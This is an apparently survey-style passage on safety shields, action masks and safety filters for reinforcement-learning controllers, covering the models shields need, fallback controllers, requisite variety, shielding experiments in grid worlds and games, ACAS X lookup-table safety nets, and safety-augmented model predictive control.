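Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of shielding. Shielding requires an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when, and they argue that this is unavoidable whenever an action's safety depends on the state of the environment. Their shield also stops protecting the system once an observation contradicts the model. The algorithm that computes the shield counts such an observation as a win for the system, so the shield allows every action from then on.

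Carr and colleagues show that if a shield only has to avoid bad states, its model must list every transition that can occur but can leave out the probabilities. The list may also include transitions that never occur, which makes the shield stricter but not less safe. For the car, the list would have to include the case where a tenth of a second of full braking reduces the speed by only 0.3 m/s.

Engineers can also learn the model from data, but the guarantee then depends on the data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that statistical errors in a single best estimate of the dynamics undermine the shield. Its method computes a shield for a range of models compatible with the data, which makes the shield safe with high confidence but not certainty. That confidence applies only to the system that produced the data, so recordings made on dry roads would not support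 a guarantee in the rain. When data is scarce, a cautious shield blocks many actions, while an optimistic one allows too many. In the experiments in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), shields built on robust estimates relied mainly on their fallback for the first 1,000 episodes, until the first model update. Shields built on optimistic estimates treated almost all actions as safe from the start.

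### When there is no safe way to stop

The car can fall back on stopping, because it stays safe when stationary beside a wall. Many systems have no such safe state. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and 1 to 2 litres per second flow in when the valve is open. After each switch, the valve must keep its new setting for at least three seconds. The tank can overflow if the valve stays open and run dry if it stays closed, so the shield has to keep acting. It blocks the valve from opening above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres, and forces it open when the level gets too low.

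Schneider, working in computer security, identified the underlying problem. "Nobody may wait more than 60 seconds for a resource" is a safety property, but no monitor can enforce it by halting the program, because "the passage of time cannot be stopped". Halting does work if the limit is 60 program steps. Physical systems are like the case with seconds, because a drone keeps falling after its software halts.

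In such systems the fallback controller must itself be capable. A light aircraft that loses its engine at 1,000 metres and glides 10 metres forward for every metre it drops can reach a landing place up to 10 kilometres away. A fallback that only holds the wings level will save the aircraft if a suitable field lies straight ahead. One that can choose a field and turn towards it will save the aircraft in many more places, but is much harder to write and verify.

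*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) proves a safety theorem for a shield that, like model predictive shielding, tests each action by predicting the system's path under a backup policy. A weak backup policy therefore leaves the learner less freedom to act. The theorem assumes that the learned model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated uncertainty covers its real errors with high probability.

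The fallback still has less to do than the learner, since it has to land the aircraft but not deliver the cargo. A fallback that should also serve the task needs more capability. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) say in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* that existing shields commonly choose the substitute action without regard to later performance. Their shield simulates safe paths ahead and uses the results to choose the action. It improves performance on grid puzzles by doing some of the planning that the learner would otherwise have to do.

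### When the filter lacks a measurement

So far the filter has had the true gap and speed. If the distance sensor can be wrong by 5 metres either way, a reading of 45 metres means a gap between 40 and 50 metres. To guarantee the required gap of 42.8 metres, the filter needs a reading of at least 47.8 metres.

Carr and colleagues handle this problem in general with a shield that tracks every state consistent with the observations so far and allows an action only if it is safe in all of those states. In one of their examples, switching on a light is harmless unless there is a gas leak. Without a gas sensor, a shield that has to account for possible leaks must keep the light off permanently.

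The wet road is another problem of this kind. A filter that receives only gap and speed cannot distinguish a wet road from a dry one, so it has to require 70 metres on both or risk a crash in the rain. A sensor for road grip would remove this dilemma, but only if someone builds it and its readings are accurate.

Sometimes no action is safe in every possible state. Suppose a car in fog is too close to an obstacle to stop, and its sensors cannot determine whether the obstacle is in the left or the right lane. Each lane is safe in one case and fatal in the other, so the shield has no safe action to allow. It should have slowed the car much earlier, which requires reasoning about what the sensors will and won't detect later.

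That reasoning takes a lot of computation. With 20 possible states, the observations might leave open any of over a million combinations of states (2²⁰ − 1). Carr and colleagues note that finding a policy that reaches the goal and never enters a bad state is EXPTIME-complete, which means the worst-case computing time grows exponentially with the size of the model. They add that practical methods exist.

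### The size of the grid

Even with perfect sensors, calculating the safe set can take too much computation. The direct method divides each state variable into intervals and checks, for every cell of the resulting grid, whether failure is avoidable. With k intervals for each of d variables, the grid has kᵈ cells.

The car has two variables, gap and speed, so dividing each into 100 intervals gives 10,000 cells. Six variables give 100⁶, or a trillion cells, which take up a terabyte at one byte each. This is consistent with Oh and colleagues' practical limit of about six variables for the method. A drone has twelve variables: three each for position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation. At 100 intervals each, its table would fill a trillion one-terabyte disks. Ten intervals each would reduce the table to one terabyte, but in a room 5 metres high, the drone's height would be recorded only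 in half-metre intervals.

The count applies only to grids. Barrier functions and predictive filters do not need the table, but they often cover only part of the safe set.

### Requisite variety

The law of requisite variety is a general argument against simple rules. It comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, and the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set it out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). A disturbance occurs, a regulator responds, and a table gives the outcome for each pair. In this table, the disturbance is the road surface, and the response is how far from a wall a car travelling at 20 m/s starts to brake fully.

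| Road surface | Brake at 40 m | Brake at 67 m | Brake at 200 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry (5 m/s²) | stops at the wall | stops 27 m short | stops 160 m short |
| Wet (3 m/s²) | hits at 12.6 m/s | stops at the wall | stops 133 m short |
| Ice (1 m/s²) | hits at 17.9 m/s | hits at 16.3 m/s | stops at the wall |

No outcome occurs twice in the same column, so a regulator that always gives the same response leaves three possible outcomes. In general,

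number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

With two responses, there are at least two outcomes. The regulator needs all three responses to stop at the wall on every surface. It also needs to tell the surfaces apart, which is why Ashby describes regulation as limited by the information a channel can carry.

The law limits how precise a simple external rule can be, since one fixed response can't produce the same result in varied conditions. The rule can still be safe, because safety doesn't require the same result. Braking at 200 metres prevents a crash on all three surfaces, even though the car stops in a different place on each and, on a dry road, far earlier than it needs to.

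It also doesn't require the variety to be in any particular part of the system. The rule could brake at 200 metres only on ice and leave the other surfaces to the learner, or a sensor and a longer rule could handle all three. Physical design can also reduce the variety the controller needs. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an encyclopaedia entry, subtracts a term for buffering, which is any passive reduction of disturbances. For example, tyres that gripped equally well on wet and dry roads would merge two rows of the table into one.

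Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, goes further and calls the law "a limited tautology" that may cause designers of controllers to miss options. The criticism is fair, at least for this table, because the inequality follows from counting once the entries within each column all differ. Whether a real machine has such a table is an empirical question.

### How much the rule can leave out

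The best reply to all these limits is that a rule needs to cover only what bears on safety, which may be a small part of the task. Alshiekh and colleagues argue that the computation their shields require depends on the specification and a very abstract model, and not on parts of the state that are irrelevant to safety. In their tank example, the learner has to save energy without being given a model of how the heater's consumption varies with the water level. The shield needs no such model, only the water level, the valve setting and the time since the last switch. The whole game that the algorithm solves has 602 states.

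The gap between the two is much larger in *Seaquest*, the submarine game Alshiekh and colleagues used. The learner receives images of the screen and has to steer, shoot and collect divers. The shield makes the submarine surface before the oxygen runs out and stops it from surfacing without a diver while there is still plenty of oxygen. To do this it needs only the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers on board, so a filter like this can be far simpler than a competent player.

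However, Alshiekh and colleagues' shield gets those three numbers directly from the game simulator, not from the images. A car has no simulator to supply the distance to a pedestrian or the grip of the road, so the engineer must measure these quantities or train a network to estimate them. The rule "do not hit pedestrians" is short, but a filter that enforces it has to recognise a pedestrian at night in the rain, which a small learner may fail to do.

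## Experiments that add a rule while the learner trains

Oh and colleagues' theorem doesn't limit how long training takes or guarantee that a small network will succeed. Researchers have studied both questions by training the same learner with and without an enforced rule.

### The first shielding experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues ran such comparisons in 2017 on four tasks. In one, a robot had to visit the coloured regions of a 9 × 9 grid in a set order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. In a 15 × 9 version, it had to avoid the walls and another robot that circled the centre. The robot received a reward for finishing the route and a penalty for breaking a safety rule.

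The algorithm described earlier built each shield from the safety rules and an exact model of the grid. Building the shield took 2 seconds for the smaller grid and 0.6 seconds for the larger one. The learner then submitted either one move or a ranked list of three. The shield carried out the first safe move submitted, or substituted a safe move if none was safe.

Only the unshielded learners received negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster, partly because they made extra updates. When the shield rejected moves, the learner updated its estimates for those moves as well as for the one the shield carried out, so it could update its estimates for four moves in a single step. Results also depended on the set-up. On the larger grid, only the learner that listed three moves and paid no penalty for rejected ones found the best route. On the smaller grid, an unshielded learner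 with a large penalty for unsafe moves never reached the top score.

The second task was to drive a simulated car clockwise around a block. A small network received the car's position and heading and chose one of eight directions. The only information the shield needed was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The unshielded car improved throughout training but was still crashing at the end, while the shielded car learned faster and never crashed. In the water tank task described earlier, all the learners found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner.

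In the submarine game *Seaquest*, the shield prevented every violation of its two rules about surfacing, but it did not make the rest of the game easier, and the score did not change.

### Lava and a patrolling adversary

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, made similar comparisons on two small grid worlds. They trained networks with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, and averaged the results of five runs per condition.

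In the first world, the robot has to reach a goal by crossing slippery tiles next to lava. It has a 10% chance of sliding north or south, depending on the tilt of the tile. Reaching the goal earns 1 point, and falling into the lava loses 1 point. For each action, the shield calculates the probability that the robot will ever fall into the lava if it takes that action and then moves as safely as possible. The shield removes every action whose probability exceeds a threshold, 0.01 in one condition and 0.001 in the other. If every action exceeds the threshold, it allows only the least dangerous one.

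With either threshold, the shielded learner earned a high reward early in training and fell into the lava only a few times. Some falls were expected because both thresholds allow some risk. The unshielded learner reached a reasonable reward but fell in throughout training.

Some of those falls probably came from random exploration, but the reward may also favour taking risks, as the drone's did. Suppose the robot can take a 10-step route with a 5% chance of ending in the lava or a 25-step detour with no risk. With a discount factor of 0.99, the short route has an expected return of about 0.99¹⁰ × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.81, and the detour about 0.99²⁵ = 0.78. A learner that maximised its return would take the short route and fall into the lava one time in twenty.

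In the second world, an adversary patrols a fixed route and the robot must reach the goal while avoiding it. The robot loses 0.01 points for each step and 1 point if it is captured. The threshold was zero, and the shield assumed that the adversary could make any move at any time. The shielded learner soon reached the goal and kept avoiding the adversary. The unshielded learner never learned to avoid capture. Its reward stayed low, and the number of captures rose steadily until training ended.

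The reward doesn't explain this second failure, because a robot that avoided the adversary and reached the goal would have scored much better. Pranger and Könighofer's explanation is that the shielded learner could concentrate on the task, while the unshielded one had to learn by trial and error how to avoid capture. Their software generates the shield's model from the definition of the grid world, so the shield had detailed information about the environment from the start. They note that their current method works only for small state spaces.

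### How an action mask works

In both of these worlds, the shield reached the learner as an action mask. A network that chooses from a fixed list of actions outputs a score for each one, called a logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of action i = exp(scoreᵢ) / sum of exp(score) over all actions

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four actions that all have a score of 1, so each has a probability of 0.25. Suppose the learner picks action 1 and earns a return of 1. A policy-gradient algorithm, such as PPO, raises the score of the chosen action in proportion to one minus its probability. It lowers each other action's score in proportion to that action's probability.

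Suppose action 3 is invalid. Before the softmax, the mask replaces action 3's score with a huge negative number, such as −100 million. The exponential of that number is practically zero, so the other three actions share all the probability.

| | Action 1 (chosen) | Action 2 | Action 3 (invalid) | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without mask | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Change in score without mask | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
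| Probability with mask | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Change in score with mask | +0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

The mask prevents the learner from picking action 3 and prevents the update from changing that action's score. Huang and Ontañón prove that the resulting update is still a correct policy gradient for the masked learner. The standard policy gradient theorem requires only differentiability, and in any given state the mask either leaves a score unchanged or replaces it with a constant, both of which are differentiable operations.

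### Masks against penalties

Huang and Ontañón tested masks in a simple real-time strategy game, where the learner earned 1 point each time it harvested resources and 1 point each time it delivered them to its base. Each action had eight parts, including the square of the unit to command, what that unit should do and in which direction. Usually only two squares held a unit that the learner could command, so a random choice of square was valid 12.5% of the time on a 4 × 4 map but only 0.35% of the time on a 24 × 24 map.

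The learners trained with PPO for 500,000 steps, with four random seeds for each condition. In one condition, a mask limited which units the learner could choose to command and to attack, though it could still get the other parts of an action wrong. In the others, the learner had no mask and lost 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 point for each invalid action, depending on the condition. The learners that had trained with a mask were also tested without it. The table gives the average return at the end, where 40 counts as solving the task.

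| Map | Chance that a random unit choice is valid | Best result with any penalty | With mask | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 12.5% | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 2% | 0.5 | 40.0 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 0.8% | 1.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.35% | 0.5 | 40.0 | 17.4 |

On the smallest map, a penalty of 0.01 worked about as well as the mask, although learning took longer (14% of the training time instead of 9%). On the larger maps, none of the penalties produced a return above 1. With the mask, the learner solved every map in less than a fifth of the training time.

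The masked learners found their first reward within about 250 to 400 steps on every map. On the 10 × 10 map, the learners without a mask needed roughly 8,000 to 17,000 steps, and after that they apparently found rewards too rarely to learn from them. A larger penalty didn't help. With a penalty of 1 point, the learner on the 10 × 10 map stopped choosing invalid units but also harvested nothing. With no penalty, the learner on the largest map chose an invalid unit about 198 times in an episode of at most 200 steps.

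In *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026) call penalties a fundamentally flawed way to learn which actions are valid. Whether an action is valid in a given state never changes, so the learner needs only one attempt to find out. Rewards are noisy, so the learner has to average them over many attempts, and if the penalty is part of the reward, the learner averages that too.

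Reboul and colleagues analyse a learner that records validity separately. In their model, an action is valid if a weighted sum of d features is positive, and each attempt reveals the exact value of the sum. Each attempt that provides new information therefore gives one equation in the d unknown weights, so a sensible learner makes at most d mistakes, however many states and actions there are. This could help when computing the mask takes a lot of computation, as in structural engineering, where checking one design change may require extensive simulation.

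How the programmer implements the mask also affects training. Huang and Ontañón tried a naive version that used the mask to choose actions but calculated the updates from the unmasked probabilities. It solved the three smaller maps and nearly solved the largest, where it needed 49% of the training time instead of 18%. Its policy also changed much more abruptly from one update to the next.

Without the mask, the learners that had trained with it chose empty squares about 150 to 165 times per episode on the two largest maps. They still earned 17 points there, far more than any learner trained with penalties. On the smallest map, the best learner trained with penalties did better than them.

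This experiment is relevant because its rule changes the learner's choices and updates in the same way a safety mask does. It does not test safety itself, since an invalid action in this game only wastes a turn.

### How an unmasked learner loses the actions it needs

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) explains why training without a mask can go so badly. In its example, the learner starts at one end of a corridor with a staircase at the other end, and the action "descend" works only on the staircase.

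While the learner is in the corridor, "descend" is useless, so each update tends to lower its score there. These updates also lower its score on the staircase, because the network uses the same weights in every state and its inputs in the two places are similar in many respects. By the time the learner reaches the staircase, it has almost no chance of choosing "descend", the one action it needs. The mask prevents this because updates don't change the score of a masked action, as in the table of four actions.

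Zabounidis and colleagues prove a bound on this effect for an action that is invalid in every state the learner has visited but valid in a state it has not yet reached. With n actions that all start out equally likely,

probability of the action in the new state ≤ exp(−K) / n

Each update adds to K the learning rate times the overlap between the network's internal features in the new state and in the visited states, weighted by how strongly the update pushed down the action's probability. The proof assumes that these features stay fixed, that the overlap is positive and that an invalid action is always worse than the best valid one. Many algorithms add a bonus for keeping the action probabilities spread out, which lets the invalid action's probability fall but keeps it above zero.

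The effect appeared in Craftax, a game with 43 actions in which the player explores a dungeon. Without a mask, the probability of choosing "descend" on a staircase began at 1/43, or 0.023, and dropped below 0.0001 within 50 million frames, which corresponds to a K of about 5.4. At that level, the learner would go down about once in every 10,000 times it stood on a staircase. The probability stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames and recovered only once the learner was reaching staircases often enough to relearn the action's value. With a mask, the probability stayed between about 0.5 and 1. In a second game, the probability of opening an adjacent door fell from 0.09 to below 0.001 without a mask.

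A penalty for invalid actions should make the problem worse because it pushes their scores down further. Actions that are rarely valid are most at risk, and these can include emergency actions. An aircraft controller that trains mostly on normal flights, and is penalized each time it tries an emergency procedure unnecessarily, could likewise learn not to use that procedure even when it is needed.

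Learners trained with a mask can also come to depend on it, because they never have to work out which actions are valid. When Zabounidis and colleagues removed the mask, their learners' score in Craftax fell to −0.9, a much worse collapse than Huang and Ontañón saw.

### Two driving tasks with a safety filter

Oh and colleagues tested their theorem in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot tasks. They used a small robot with two driven wheels. In the Goal task, it must reach a fixed point inside a square wall without hitting the wall or any of four pillars. In the Circle task, it must drive along a circle as fast as possible without crossing the surrounding wall.

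They compared four training methods, with five random seeds each. Two used soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm, with a filter. One filter used a trained network to estimate whether the robot was still in a safe state. The other was the simulating filter described earlier, with its learned fallback controller and a horizon of 100 steps. The third method was SAC without a filter, where a violation ended the episode and the learner lost all later rewards. The fourth was constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits the expected total cost of violations.

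No run with the simulating filter had a violation on either task. Runs with the other filter had some violations, but fewer than runs with unfiltered SAC or CPO. CPO had the most violations on Goal, and unfiltered SAC had the most on Circle.

On Goal, both filtered learners ended with about the same return as unfiltered SAC after 100,000 steps. CPO was well behind at that point but caught up with longer training. On Circle, the learner with the simulating filter learned much faster than the others and ended with a significantly higher return after 150,000 steps. CPO had a very low return by then and did not catch up even with longer training.

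Oh and colleagues think the layout of the tasks explains the difference. On Circle, the reward encourages the robot to drive fast close to a wall, so a learner that tries to improve its score often crashes and loses the rest of the episode. The filter prevents those crashes, so the learner spends its time on useful driving. On Goal, the shortest path often avoids the pillars and the wall, so the filter has fewer mistakes to prevent.

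The comparison with CPO is less informative than the one with SAC. Oh and colleagues state that all the methods had the same model capacity, but their appendix lists two layers of 256 units for the SAC networks and two layers of 64 for CPO. The step counts also leave out building the filter. Its fallback controller, a network of the same size as the learner, trained for 2 million steps, 13 to 20 times as many as the learner. The violation counts cover only the learner's training.

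### Robots that play against an opponent

Wu and colleagues ran a similar experiment with an opponent that tries to exploit the learner's weaknesses. Two four-legged robots start at opposite ends of a field measuring 5.2 by 3 metres, and the first to reach the other's line wins. A robot that breaks a safety rule loses at once, as in the games their theorem covers. In a second version, one robot attacks and the other defends a line until time runs out.

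Wu and colleagues first trained a filter against a simulated opponent that tried to make the robot fail, then used it both while training the players and during matches. The rival methods used no filter in training. They handled violations by ending the episode, subtracting a penalty or limiting the expected level of violations. Wu and colleagues also tested each rival with the same filter added only for the matches. All the players had the same network architecture and training schedule. For each method, players from five training runs played 31,200 simulated games in each version.

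| How the player trained | Filter in matches | Wins, symmetric | Games without violation, symmetric | Wins, asymmetric | Games without violation, asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the filter | yes | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Violation ends the episode | no | 56.0% | 84.2% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| Violation ends the episode | yes | 51.3% | 87.6% | 46.0% | 69.1% |
| Adaptive penalty for violations | no | 37.2% | 69.1% | 63.0% | 67.6% |
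| Adaptive penalty for violations | yes | 44.6% | 91.5% | 49.5% | 75.7% |

Adding the filter only for matches made every rival safer in the symmetric game but changed its win rate by at most 7.4 percentage points. In the asymmetric game, it reduced the win rate of three of the four rivals, one by 22 points. These rivals had learned to move in ways that the filter doesn't allow, so it kept interrupting them. Jun and Joa's bound on the loss from adding a filter late is weakest in this situation.

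The players that trained with the filter were also hard to exploit. In the symmetric game, their strongest opponent won 11 more games per 100 than it lost, compared with 54 to 75 more for the rivals' strongest opponents. During training, the filtered players began to use feints and sudden turns earlier. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the filter, which braked or steadied the robot near danger, leaving the learner free to experiment with tactics.

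The players that used the learned filter throughout still committed a violation in about one game in ten. Wu and colleagues also tested real robots against a human, with ten trials in each role. As attacker, the robot trained with the filter reached the line seven times and avoided violations eight times. The best alternative, which had no filter, reached the line five times and avoided violations six times. Ten trials are too few to tell us much about the size of the difference. A CPO-trained robot defended ten times without a violation but never stopped the human.

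### Exploration, data and capacity

In most of these experiments, the researchers changed the rule but not the learner's network. If the same network fails without the rule and succeeds with it, it was evidently large enough for the task with the rule in place. It might still have been too small for the harder task of doing the job and following the rule unaided.

Some of the results rule out the possibility that the rule made up for a learner's lack of capacity. On Alshiekh and colleagues' grids, the learner used tabular Q-learning, so it had enough capacity without the shield. On Huang and Ontañón's smallest map, one learner without a mask solved the task, so the network could represent both the task and the rule.

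The best evidence comes from Craftax, where Zabounidis and colleagues added an extra output for each action to the masked network and trained these outputs to predict whether each action was valid. The predictions were right 99% of the time. When they replaced the true mask with these predictions, their strongest network scored 43.2, compared with 43.9 for the same kind of network trained without a mask. The network could represent the rule, so the earlier collapse of "descend" was a failure of training.

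The other cases are less clear. The network that never learned to avoid the patrolling adversary may have explored badly, or it may have been too small to predict the adversary's movements. Pranger and Könighofer did not try a larger network.

A rule can also make up for missing data. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares shielded and unshielded learners that train only on recorded data, so exploration during training can't explain any difference between them. With small datasets, the shielded learners did consistently better, both on average and in the worst 1% of cases. With enough data, the unshielded learners tended to catch up without extra capacity, which suggests that the shield had been making up for a lack of data.

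Some filters add capacity of their own. Oh and colleagues' filtered robot used a second network as large as the learner during both training and testing, so its results come from a system with more capacity than the unfiltered robot. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* helps separate the effect of a shield's knowledge from the effect of shielding itself. It compares an unshielded learner, one whose shield learns its model from experience, and one whose shield has the true model from the start. The difference between the two shielded learners measures how much the supplied model helps.

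Zabounidis and colleagues come closest to the two-by-two test because they trained several kinds of network on Craftax. A simple network without memory scored 26.9 without the mask and 30.4 with it. Their strongest network, which includes a transformer and can remember earlier observations, scored 43.9 and 45.6. The mask raised the weaker network's score by 3.5 points and the stronger one's by 1.7, an interaction of +1.8 points. The weaker network with the mask still scored 13.5 points lower than the stronger one without it. The two networks differ in memory and design, so this gap doesn't measure the effect of size.

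## Experiments that vary the learner's size or skill

Few experiments on control vary both the learner and the rule. In the most direct one, researchers at the German Aerospace Center varied the size of a network for aircraft collision avoidance and used a stored table to correct every mistake it made.

### A network with a list of its mistakes

ACAS X is a family of systems that warn of approaching aircraft and advise how to avoid them. The version for drones can advise a weak or strong turn to either side, or report "clear of conflict", meaning no manoeuvre is necessary. Its designers divided the possible encounters into a grid of states and calculated a score for each advisory in each state. In flight, the system looks up the current state in the resulting table and issues the advisory with the best score. The tables are too big for current aircraft computers. A horizontal table needs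 more than 2 gigabytes even after thinning by a factor of about 180, while a flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory.

A neural network can reproduce most of such a table in far less space, but a single wrong advisory could turn a plane towards the other aircraft. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, studied a way to correct these errors. They trained a network on every state in the table, then ran it on the same states. Wherever its advisory differed from the table's, they stored the state and the correct advisory in a list of exceptions. In flight, the system rounds the measured state to the nearest grid point and looks it up in the list. If the state is there, the system issues the stored advisory. Otherwise, it issues the network's.

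The list is a safety filter that intervenes in exactly the states where the network is wrong. On the grid, the network and the list together always give the same advisory as the original table, however inaccurate the network is.

Christensen and colleagues built these safety nets for two simplified, open-source versions of ACAS X. The horizontal system uses 40 networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to closest approach. Each has three inputs and covers 53,792 states. The vertical system, which advises climbs and descents, uses nine networks with four inputs and about 4 million states each.

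Christensen and colleagues tried networks with 2, 3, 5 and 7 hidden layers and between 25 and 200 units per layer, and trained each design five times. The list was shortest with three to five layers. Wider layers helped only up to 50 or 100 units. Beyond that, the typical result stayed about the same, but results varied more between training runs. The researchers think that shallower networks cannot represent the boundaries between advisories and that deeper ones are harder to train. Capacity was therefore the main obstacle only for the smallest networks.

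The training target mattered at least as much. Earlier networks learned the score of every advisory. Networks that learned only which advisory was best typically left at most a tenth as many states to the list, and the difference was clearest among small networks. Some of the apparent lack of capacity came from training networks to reproduce scores that the system did not need.

The final horizontal networks each have three layers of 100 units and about 21,000 parameters. The vertical ones each have five layers of 100 units and about 42,000 parameters.

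| System | All networks | List of exceptions | Total | States the networks get right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB | 99.65% |
| Vertical | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB | 97.77% |

The vertical list is so long because 2.23% of 36 million states is still more than 800,000 exceptions. A few of the nine networks probably account for most of them, since in the earlier trials the typical vertical network had exceptions for a much smaller share of its states than the typical horizontal one. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact file format would shrink the whole vertical system to about 20 MiB.

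A stored exception takes about 280 bytes in the vertical system, so each extra percentage point of errors adds about 97 MiB to the list of exceptions, almost 70 times the combined size of all nine networks. In the horizontal system, each extra point adds about 4.3 MiB, more than the combined size of all 40 networks. Improving a network therefore takes much less storage than listing its errors, as long as a larger or better-trained network makes fewer of them.

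At the other extreme, a "network" that always output "clear of conflict" would also give a correct system, provided the list contained every state that calls for a manoeuvre. Christensen and colleagues point out that their worst design meets the same verification requirements as their best, and that the choice of design affects only the resources the system needs. If a violation is any advisory that differs from the table, the rule completely replaces the network's capability.

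### Where the right answers came from

The list can do this only because the original table already contains the correct advisory for every state, which the engineer needs to find where a network is wrong. The capability comes from the calculation that produced the table, and the network only compresses the result.

In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compressed the tables without any network. A binary decision diagram is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, here about the binary digits of the encounter state, in which identical branches are merged. Each of their five tables covers about 90 million states and takes up 944 MB, much of it scores that the diagrams leave out. The diagrams take up between 1.8 and 2.8 MB each and give the correct advisory in every state. Boniol and colleagues put an earlier combination of networks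 and exceptions, from 2021, at 65 MB or more per table. A learner may therefore be unnecessary once the full solution exists. However, without the scores, the diagrams cannot handle several approaching aircraft at once, because the system has to combine the scores for each aircraft. Networks trained only on the best advisory should have the same problem.

Boniol and colleagues also compared five of the older networks, used without a list of exceptions, with the tables. The networks matched the tables in 92% to 99% of the "clear of conflict" states, but in only 57% to 70% of the states that required a manoeuvre. Most states are "clear of conflict", so average accuracy can be high even when the networks are often wrong in the states that matter most.

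The safety net's guarantee is also limited to the grid points. Unlike the original system, the safety net rounds to a grid point instead of interpolating between neighbouring ones. In the horizontal system, the 41 values for the other aircraft's bearing are about 9 degrees apart on average, so rounding can shift the bearing by several degrees. The 2021 version used formal verification to cover the regions between grid points, but only for one pair of aircraft speeds and one value of the time variable.

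The tables may also be wrong. Earlier researchers proposed ten properties that the system should have and verified them on some of the networks. Boniol and colleagues found that four of the ten fail in at least one of the original tables, and a safety net would reproduce those failures exactly.

The sizes also do not carry over to a real aircraft, because the simplified horizontal system assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues calculate that a grid covering the full range of speeds and distances would have about 1.2 billion states for each network instead of 53,792.

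### Checking a whole plan at every step

Most control problems have too many states to list, so the filter has to check each proposal as it arrives. Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*, start with a controller that plans by optimisation. At each step, it searches for the best sequence of actions that respects all limits and ends in a region where a simple end controller can take over. It carries out the first action and plans again. The search is slow, so they trained a network to output the whole plan directly.

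The network's plans are sometimes unsafe, so the system always keeps a safe fallback plan as well. At each step, it does the following:

1. Measure the state and get a new plan from the network.
2. Simulate the plan with the model and check that it respects every limit and ends in the end region.
3. If it passes, compare its predicted cost with that of the fallback plan and choose the cheaper one. If it fails, choose the fallback plan.
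4. Carry out the first action of the chosen plan.
5. Make the next fallback plan by deleting that first action and adding one action from the end controller.

This check needs only one simulation, whereas the predictive filters described earlier solve an optimisation problem at every step. For a simulated quadcopter, the network and the check together take about 0.2 milliseconds on a laptop processor, roughly four orders of magnitude less than the full optimisation.

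As with those filters, safety follows by induction. The system must start with a safe fallback plan, which is easy to construct if it starts at rest. At each later step, the remainder of the previous safe plan is still safe, and the end controller extends it by one step, so the system always has a safe plan to choose, whatever the network proposes.

The cost comparison in step 3 gives a second guarantee, that the system approaches its target. The end controller has to satisfy one more condition: each action it takes must reduce the predicted cost of the rest of the journey by at least the cost of that action. It follows that

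cost of the next fallback plan ≤ cost of the current plan − cost of the action just taken

For example, if the current plan costs 10 and its first action costs 2, the next fallback plan costs at most 8. The system accepts a new plan from the network only if it costs no more than the fallback, so the plan it chooses also costs at most 8. The total cost of all the actions therefore can't exceed the cost of the first plan. Every step spent away from the target adds a cost that grows with the distance, so the distance must shrink towards zero.

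Unlike most of the filters discussed so far, which guarantee only safety, this one also guarantees progress. If the network outputs nonsense, the system still follows its initial plan to the end region, where the end controller takes it the rest of the way. The initial plan and the end controller are enough to reach the target, and a good network only makes the trip more efficient.

Hose and colleagues also work out how accurate a network would have to be for its plans always to pass the safety check. They train it to imitate a more cautious optimiser, whose plans stay safe even if every action is wrong by up to ε. Every plan the network makes passes if, in every state where the optimiser has a solution, each of the network's actions is within ε of the optimiser's. The system might still choose the fallback plan because it scores better on the control objective.

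The cautious optimiser has to keep some distance from every limit. In the simplest version, a wrong action shifts the next state by up to some amount e, and each later step can multiply the shift by a factor L. After k steps, the plan needs a margin of

e × (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹)

With L = 1.5, the margin after ten steps is 113 times e, which often leaves no usable room. Hose and colleagues used a better version that assumes a feedback controller steadily corrects the errors, so the margin levels off.

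They tested the method in simulation on a chemical reactor and on a quadcopter flying near a wall.

| | Reactor | Quadcopter |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 10 |
| Network parameters | about 3,000 | about 1 million |
| Network plans that are safe in new states | 99% | 72% |
| Safe runs with the network alone | 99.9% | 84.8% |
| Safe runs with the check | 100% | 100% |
| How often the system used the fallback plan | 48.8% | 8.16% |

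In one run, the quadcopter without the check flew into the wall. With the check, the system replaced the network's plan at three 0.1-second steps, and the quadcopter missed the wall.

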